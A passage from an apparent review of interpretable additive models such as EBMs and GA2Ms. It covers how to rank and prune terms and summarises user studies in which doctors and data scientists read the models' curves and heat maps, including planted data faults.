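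Centring distorts the ranking of contributions, and grouping doesn't fix this. If a patient takes two drugs with the same effect, the one that fewer patients take gets the larger contribution and ranks higher on the list.

### Ranking terms across the whole model

The terms for a single patient have a natural order, but the terms of the whole model can be ranked in several ways. For models with fewer than about 50 terms, Caruana and colleagues recommend keeping the groupings experts already know instead of ranking the terms. For larger models, they suggest three measures: the drop in AUC when the term is removed, how well the term predicts on its own, and the largest contribution it can make for any patient. They find that no single measure is best but a combination works well.

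Other researchers use the average size of a term's contributions, ignoring their signs, or the variance of those contributions, as Zhang and colleagues describe in their review. An invented example shows how these measures can disagree:

| Term | Patients who have it | Contribution, with / without | Average size | Variance | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare drug | 1% | +1.98 / −0.02 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 1.98 |
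| Common condition | 50% | +0.15 / −0.15 | 0.150 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| Frequent visits | 50% | +0.25 / −0.25 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.25 |

The rare drug ranks last by average size, second by variance and first by largest size. It ranks higher by variance than by average size because squaring gives extra weight to large contributions. Frequent visits rank first on two of the measures, but if the model also had a nearly identical visit count, removing frequent visits and refitting would barely reduce accuracy, so they would rank last by that measure.

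The right measure depends on the question. A hospital planning beds can use average size, because the total over many patients matters. Someone looking for dangerous errors should also sort by largest size, because a wrong curve for a rare drug could badly mislead the doctors of the few patients who take it. For example, etoposide is second on patient 2's list but could rank very low by average size if few patients receive it.

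### How many terms people can use

Several experiments have measured what happens as explanations get longer, but none has established a limit for a list like patient 1's. In the closest, *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) asked 305 people to study and memorise plots covering 4, 8 or 12 features of an additive model of house prices. Reading time rose with the number of plots, and the fitted equation implies about 14% more time for each curve, 7% for each straight line and 5% for each bar in a bar chart. At that rate, going from 4 curves to 12 would nearly triple the reading time. The participants were also fairly skilled readers, since most of the 1,318 people who attempted the survey failed the screening.

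Abdul and colleagues use this result to simplify models. Their method smooths some curves, replaces others with straight lines that fit into a single bar chart, and drops the weakest features. On some datasets, the simplified models were as accurate as the full additive model and took about as little time to read as a short linear one.

More detail can also make people worse at using a model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave 998 people a linear model of New York apartment prices. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The predictions for typical apartments were the same in every version. People could guess the model's predictions best when they saw two weights and worst when they saw eight, with the hidden-weight versions in between.

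Visible weights also made people less likely to correct an obviously excessive price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In a later experiment, a note about the unusual combination nearly eliminated this difference, which suggests that the extra numbers had distracted people from it. Eight is not a limit for sorted lists, because a doctor reading one doesn't have to calculate the prediction. But the doctor still has to notice when something about the patient makes the prediction wrong.

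*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested longer lists on 125 people. Its explanations add up weights for things visible in a photograph, such as a bed or a sofa. People correctly recognised 71.7% of the listed items when the list had 8 and 56.8% when it had 32. Most wanted no more than 32. These percentages probably don't carry over to medical records, because searching a photograph is harder than reading values the software has already looked up. Still, the minimum of 25 terms for patients 1 and 2 is close to that limit of 32.

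### Shorter models

One way to shorten the lists is to shorten the model. An EBM that cycles through its features keeps a curve for every one, however useless. Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, remove the weaker terms after fitting. They multiply each term fⱼ by a weight βⱼ and choose the weights to minimise

Σ (y − β₀ − Σ βⱼfⱼ(xⱼ))² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

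The outer sum on the left runs over the patients. The penalty on the right, called the LASSO, pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ removes more terms. The researchers do not allow negative weights, which would turn a curve upside down.

They tried this on data from 1,822 patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, to predict how fast the disease would progress. The number of terms fell from 379 to 19 with little change in the test error. They chose λ on the same test data, so the comparison is slightly optimistic.

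The 19 remaining plots may still be hard to read. The shortened model kept all ten heat maps but only nine of the 369 curves. Every heat map includes the time since the disease began, but that feature no longer has its own curve. Any effect it has by itself must now be in the heat maps, and a reader would have to combine all ten to find it. Purifying the model would bring the curve back, and the resulting 20 terms would probably be easier to understand than the 19.

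Newer methods choose the terms during training. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, build additive models from neural networks and fix the number of curves and heat maps in advance. Each curve starts as a function of a weighted mixture of all the features, and training gradually shifts the weight onto a single feature. They tested the method on data with 500 to 5,000 features, a range that includes the readmission data, and report that it was at least as accurate as other additive models. Without this selection, their neural models with heat maps could not run on more than about 100 features.

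*Genetic Generalized Additive Models* does not fix the number of terms in advance and searches for models that balance error against complexity. Over five runs on the California house prices, its compromise models had about 1% more error on average than a standard spline model and about a quarter of the complexity score. But the width of the error bars makes up 70% of that score and the number of terms only 30%. The data also have only eight features, so we can learn little from this test about a model with thousands of terms.

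How many terms a model needs depends on the data. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) selects terms from a library of 83. Models with fewer than 10 terms were less accurate than a simple linear baseline, and accuracy improved little beyond about 40 terms. The chosen model has about 45, too many for most people to remember at once, although the list for a single patient could be shorter.

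Merging features might help more with patient 1's visits. *Nonparametric Regression via Tree-Guided Feature Aggregation* (2026) combines related features into one sum if each has the same effect on the outcome. Applying this to the visits would first require replacing the overlapping counts with separate ones, which for patient 1 are 4, 6, 9 and 21. A single curve for the total of 40 would be enough if a visit mattered equally whenever it happened, but recent visits probably matter more, and merging all four counts would lose that information.

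Any method that chooses which terms to drop based on average error can drop terms that matter to only a few people. Removing etoposide, mesna and doxorubicin from the readmission model without refitting it might barely change its AUC, but would lower patient 2's log odds by 0.81 and the predicted probability from 93% to 85%. Comparing each patient's prediction before and after the cut would reveal such cases.

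## What doctors and data scientists understood from the plots

The misreadings described so far are possible, but only a few experiments have tested what real readers understand from curves and heat maps. The most direct one examined whether intensive care doctors could review a GA2M before a hospital relied on it.

### Twelve doctors and eight plots

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues trained a GA2M on MIMIC-III, the successor to the MIMIC-II database. The model predicts death in hospital from the mean and standard deviation of 17 measurements, such as breathing rate and blood acidity, over the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay. It has 34 curves and 34 heat maps, and its AUC is 0.850, compared with 0.794 for logistic regression on the same features.

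The researchers chose four curves and four heat maps for the test, half of each agreeing with medical knowledge and half contradicting it. Choosing them was difficult because many heat maps showed only a weak pattern, and the team struggled to decide whether it made medical sense. They looked for plots with relevant medical content and favoured the more important terms, so the eight were probably clearer than the model's average plot.

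Twelve doctors from the intensive care department of a German university hospital read the plots. Four had a research background, four were specialists and four were residents. They watched a ten-minute video explaining the model and both kinds of plot, then filled in a paper questionnaire while exploring the plots on a screen. They could point at a spot with the mouse to see its value.

For each plot, participants read off the contribution at a given value and found a value with a given contribution. They then judged three to five yes-or-no statements, such as whether 35 breaths per minute carries a lower risk than 30. After that, they decided whether to keep the term in the model, rated how sure they were that they understood the plot, and wrote down what had helped or hindered them.

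| Group | Correct when reading off values | Correct on yes-or-no statements | Median certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research background | 0.89 | 0.82 | Certain |
| Specialists | 1.00 | 0.89 | Between Certain and Slightly Uncertain |
| Residents | 0.84 | 0.78 | Slightly Uncertain |
| All twelve | 0.91 | 0.83 | Certain |

The score of 0.83 is based on 360 answers, 30 from each of twelve doctors. Guessing would give 0.5, and a doctor who knew 66% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.83. Hegselmann and colleagues give a margin of ±0.02, which matches the standard error for 360 independent answers. But the answers aren't independent, because the same twelve doctors all judged the same 30 statements, so the true uncertainty is larger. With four doctors in each group, the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

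Scores on the statements were similar for plots that agreed with medical knowledge and plots that contradicted it. This is reassuring, because doctors who answered from their training instead of the plot would have done worse on the contradictory ones. Scores were also similar for curves and heat maps, but the questionnaire put all four curves first, so practice may have made up for the greater difficulty of the heat maps.

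### What a correct answer meant

The questionnaire asks for the "risk of in-hospital mortality" of a patient with a certain breathing rate, but the curve shows only what breathing rate contributes. The questions about the heat maps have the same problem. For the map of heart rate and temperature, one statement is that a heart rate over 120 carries a higher risk. The map can show whether the cells above 120 have higher values, but heart rate also has its own curve, which could outweigh them. A doctor could therefore answer every question as intended and still think that the brightest cell belongs to the patients most likely to die, the same mistake as with the age and cancer map.

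The units are also in doubt. The questionnaire labels contributions to the curves as log10 odds, and one question is about which breathing rate has a contribution of −0.154. If the label is right, this contribution multiplies the odds of death by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70. If the logarithms are natural, it multiplies the odds by 0.86. Hegselmann and colleagues convert the model's baseline of −2.48 to a probability of 7.71%, which is right only for natural logarithms. In base 10, it would be 0.33%. The label is therefore probably wrong, and a doctor who trusted it would have overestimated every effect. This didn't affect the scores, because no question required a conversion.

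The researchers left out the patient counts and error bars to keep the test simple. One doctor complained that it was unclear how many patients each step represented.

The statements also made it clear to the doctors where to look. A doctor asked to compare the risk at 30 and 35 breaths per minute will see a dip there, but might miss it when reviewing 68 plots without hints. The study is good evidence that doctors can read these plots after brief training. It did not test whether they would find a harmful term on their own, or whether their decisions would make the model safer or more accurate.

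### Disagreement about which terms to keep

The doctors' decisions to keep or remove terms showed almost no agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is how often two doctors disagree about the same plot. Dₑ is how often they would disagree if all the answers were shuffled among the plots. If 60% of all the answers are "keep", two answers drawn at random differ about 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. Alpha is then 1 if two doctors looking at the same plot always agree, 0.5 if they differ 24% of the time, and 0 if they differ 48% of the time.

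The result for all twelve doctors was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10. Knowing which plot a doctor was looking at therefore barely helped predict whether the doctor would keep it.

Hegselmann and colleagues expected low agreement and attribute it to the doctors' different standards. Some doctors kept most terms and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others kept only the terms that matched their medical knowledge. But different standards alone need not reduce alpha to zero. If six doctors had kept all eight plots and the other six had rejected only the four contradictory ones, alpha would have been 0.28. If only two doctors had been strict, it would have been 0.02. So either nearly all the doctors were lenient, or the strict ones rejected different plots.

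If a hospital relies on such a review, lenient reviewers would let most of the questionable terms through. If strict reviewers disagree about which terms are questionable, the final model depends on who reviewed it. Having several doctors discuss each term might help, and the researchers recommend a joint review, but they did not test one.

### What the doctors found difficult

Doctors praised the plots as easy to use in nine comments. The most common complaints, with seven comments each, were that the patterns in the heat maps were weak and lacked sharp borders, and that risk fluctuated with small changes in a feature. Other doctors had trouble with very narrow steps, odd behaviour at extreme values, or finding a particular value in a heat map.

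Some of these problems come from the display. The researchers used one scale for all the plots, which made the heat maps look pale. They suggest giving the heat maps their own scale, although, as with the pneumonia maps, this makes weak interactions look stronger than they are. They also kept the software's default of 256 intervals per feature, each with roughly the same number of patients. These intervals can be too narrow to see where many patients have similar values, and so wide where patients are few that an outlier gets a strange contribution. Using fewer intervals would widen the narrow steps and smooth some of the fluctuations.

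The model includes the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, both as a total and as its separate components. Each has its own curve, and readers have to interpret all the curves together. A better display would not solve this problem of overlapping features.

Several comments listed contradictions with medical knowledge as an obstacle. But a contradiction is the most useful thing a plot can show someone reviewing a model. The researchers themselves removed 157 implausible measurements from the data after studying the plots. They had patient counts to help them and knew the data far better than a doctor with a ten-minute introduction.

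### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether people notice problems they haven't been told about. They put faults into US census data, trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000, and gave the plots to eleven data scientists at a large technology company. Six used an additive model in InterpretML. The other five used SHAP, a tool that takes any trained model and divides each of its predictions among the features. The study covers curves for single features and the software's rankings of features, but not heat maps.

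One fault imitated careless handling of missing values. The researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. Filling in the average also caused the drop in the lung function curve, but here it produced a spike at 38 because only high earners got the false age.

| Fault in the data | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
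| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included as two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

Together, the participants noticed these faults in 11 of 44 chances, a quarter of the time. The test was generous, since the questions asked about each affected feature by name and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Participants did better on two other issues that depended less on the plots. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

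Despite missing most of the faults, the participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One user of the additive model saw the spike at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". This person read the plot correctly, since the model had learned that 38-year-olds earn more, but accepted a false pattern because the plot was clear.

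Kaur and colleagues call this kind of over-reliance misuse. They also saw the opposite, disuse, in another user of the additive model, who dismissed the tool as a visualization that explained nothing. Both reactions came from a handful of people, so the study shows that such errors happen but not how common they are.

### Which results apply to additive models

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, 100 saw the additive model and 97 saw SHAP. For about half of each group, the researchers scrambled the feature names in the feature ranking and in the explanations of individual predictions, so that the least important features appeared most important.

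The clearest results for additive models come from the comparison with SHAP. Participants who saw the additive model answered more questions about the plots correctly than SHAP users did, felt more confident and found the task less demanding. They also doubted the model more when the names were scrambled. But SHAP was explaining a different model, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. Two of the researchers, Nori and Caruana, helped develop the additive software, which is a reason for some caution about a result in its favour but makes the study's criticisms of it more convincing.

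With both tools, scrambling the names made participants less confident that the model was reasonable but did not significantly change how ready for use they thought it was. Across the whole survey, 18.3% of participants rated the model's readiness low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds considered it ready.

When survey participants were asked what the axis labelled "score" represents in the plots for single features, 1.9% across both tools gave an accurate description and 7.5% a partly accurate one. Another 43% more or less repeated the label, and the rest were wrong.

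These percentages include SHAP users. The accurate and partly accurate answers add up to 9.4% of 197, or about 19 people. Even if all 19 had used the additive model, 81 of its 100 users could not say even roughly what the vertical axis of a curve shows. Participants who were wrong often thought the score was the outcome or the model's prediction.

### Confidence and accuracy

In the survey, participants' confidence in their understanding correlated at 0.49 with their accuracy on four multiple-choice questions, so it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy (0.49² = 0.24). The questions were also fairly easy. One asked for the third most important feature, which a reader can find in a ranked chart without knowing what the score means. A participant could therefore feel confident, answer correctly and still misunderstand the charts.

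More experienced participants read the plots more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the related correlations are weak. The correlation between experience and confidence that the explanations were reasonable is −0.17, which the paper calls strong, although it accounts for only 3% of the variation. Experience also did not guarantee that a participant would notice a problem. Of the two people who saw the additive model with scrambled names, one asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?", while the other, who had four years of experience, saw no red flags.

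The other studies also suggest that people's opinions of the plots are a poor guide to what they understood. Among the twelve doctors, those with a research background were the most certain, but the specialists gave the most correct answers. In the bicycle rental experiment by Rosenberger and colleagues, participants rated their models about 6 out of 7 for usefulness, although the insights they wrote scored low. Those scores measured how deep the insights were, not whether participants read the plots correctly, but they show that people can be satisfied with a plot without learning much from it.

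Satisfaction may depend on what people want from a plot. In *Gamut* (2019), an earlier study, professional data scientists explored additive models in an interactive program. They had different reasons for interpreting a model, adapted their explanations to their audience, and often had to balance simplicity against completeness. Many asked to use the program in their own work, which shows that they liked it but not that they read the plots correctly.

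### Several curves instead of a heat map

One remedy is to draw an interaction as several curves, like the line plot suggested for age and cancer. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes CALM, a type of model that represents interactions this way. Each feature can have several curves, and simple conditions on the other features determine which one applies. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

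In the same model, temperature has one curve for hours up to 6 am and another from 7 am. Moving from 6 to 7 am therefore changes both the hour's contribution and the temperature curve that applies, so the hour curve alone can't give the total change. A dotted line on the hour plot marks the jump from switching temperature curves, and an arrow shows its direction. Here the jump adds between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the other features.

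The researchers tested the plots on 25 people, from novices to experts in machine learning. Everyone answered two questions about the effect of the hour using CALM's curves, and two using a GA2M's curve and heat maps. They answered 54% correctly with CALM and 34% with the GA2M. These percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct answers:

| | CALM | GA2M |
|---|---|---|
| How long until the prediction falls by 50 rentals | 10 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
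| The other question | 17 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Both questions, 13 advanced or expert participants | 17 of 26 | 8 of 26 |
| Both questions, the other 12 participants | 10 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

Most of CALM's advantage comes from one question, and almost all of it comes from the more experienced participants, since the other twelve did about equally badly with both. CALM may therefore help people who already know how to read such plots more than it helps beginners, although the groups are too small to be sure.

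The order of the questions makes the comparison less reliable. Everyone used CALM first, after instructions and five warm-up questions about an artificial example. They answered 83% of the warm-up questions correctly. The GA2M appeared only with the bicycle data, so participants had no warm-up with its plots, which probably favoured CALM. Coming second could have hurt the GA2M if people were tired, or helped it if they had become familiar with the data. A fairer test would give both formats the same warm-up and have half the participants start with the heat maps. The researchers acknowledge that they did not balance the order.

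Even so, people using the heat maps did badly on the harder question, which required them to combine the hour's own curve with its heat maps. Three of the 25 answers were correct, which is no better than guessing among eight options.

CALM is simpler than an EBM with heat maps but somewhat less accurate. On 24 datasets, the EBM predicted better on 11 and worse on one, with no clear difference on the rest. In the bicycle data, changing the hour from 8 to 10 am on a working day always lowers CALM's prediction by 353 rentals, while the GA2M's prediction usually drops by 257 to 430, depending on the other features. The GA2M predicts these rentals more accurately, so at least some of the variation that CALM leaves out is probably real.

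### Heat maps with a single peak

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, keeps the heat maps but simplifies their shapes. He argues that the maps learned by EBMs and similar models are so irregular that people can't interpret them or check them against what they know. In his model, each map can have only one smooth peak or valley:

f = a × exp(−½(u² + v²))

The height of the peak is a, which is negative for a valley. u and v are the distances from its centre along two perpendicular axes, measured in units of the peak's width. The contribution falls to 61% of the peak at one width from the centre and to 14% at two. The axes can be rotated, and the width can differ on each side of the centre. Eight numbers describe the map, whereas a heat map in InterpretML can have 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells.

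Koike's example uses three maps to predict who survived the Titanic. For one passenger, the terms add up to −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92 in log odds, a 12.8% probability of survival. The largest term, −2.012, comes from the map of age and class, which has low values for adults in the lower class.

Unlike heat maps in a GA2M, these maps also contain the effects of each feature on its own, because the model has no separate curves. The map of sex and class peaks at women in first class, but this doesn't show that sex and class interact, because two separate effects could also put the highest value there. Sex appears again in the third map, so finding its full effect still requires adding maps together. Zero is the value far from the peak, not the average contribution as in a GA2M.

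With 15 maps, the model's error on the bicycle data was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without heat maps and 49.4 for one with them. On California house prices, its error was higher than even that of the EBM without heat maps (0.589 compared with 0.550). Koike tested predictions on six datasets and compared the plots himself, but did not test readers. The doctors' complaints about weak and fluctuating patterns support his argument, but their similar scores on heat maps and curves do not.

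A smooth peak could also hide a fault in the data. The false ages in the census data were visible because the curve had a sharp spike at 38. A model that can fit only broad peaks would spread that spike over neighbouring ages, much as the spline spread out the drop in the lung function curve. The plot would be easier to read, but it would no longer show the best clue to the fault.

Readers do not always prefer simpler shapes. In the bicycle experiment, nearly everyone disliked models in which only the wind curve had to go in a single direction.

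### Language models as an aid to reading

A language model could explain a plot to readers, which might help with the most common error in the survey, not knowing what the score means. But the GPT-4 tests described earlier scored only the model's answers, not whether its descriptions helped people understand the plots. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

The planted faults would be a good way to test whether descriptions help people read the plots. Researchers could give some participants the plots alone and others the plots with a description, then count how many faults each group found. Some descriptions should be deliberately wrong, to measure how often people accept a false explanation.

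That risk is serious because people in the survey readily made up explanations. One SHAP user reasoned that widowed people earn more because they are more likely to inherit. A language model could just as easily explain the spike at 38 as the age when careers take off, and a reader who was starting to suspect the data might then stop investigating. A more useful description would mention that 38 is exactly the average age and suggest checking how missing values were handled.

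Ordinary software can provide some of the help without a language model. It can convert a contribution to an odds ratio or to a change in a particular patient's probability, and it can add the value in a heat map cell to the matching values on the two features' curves.
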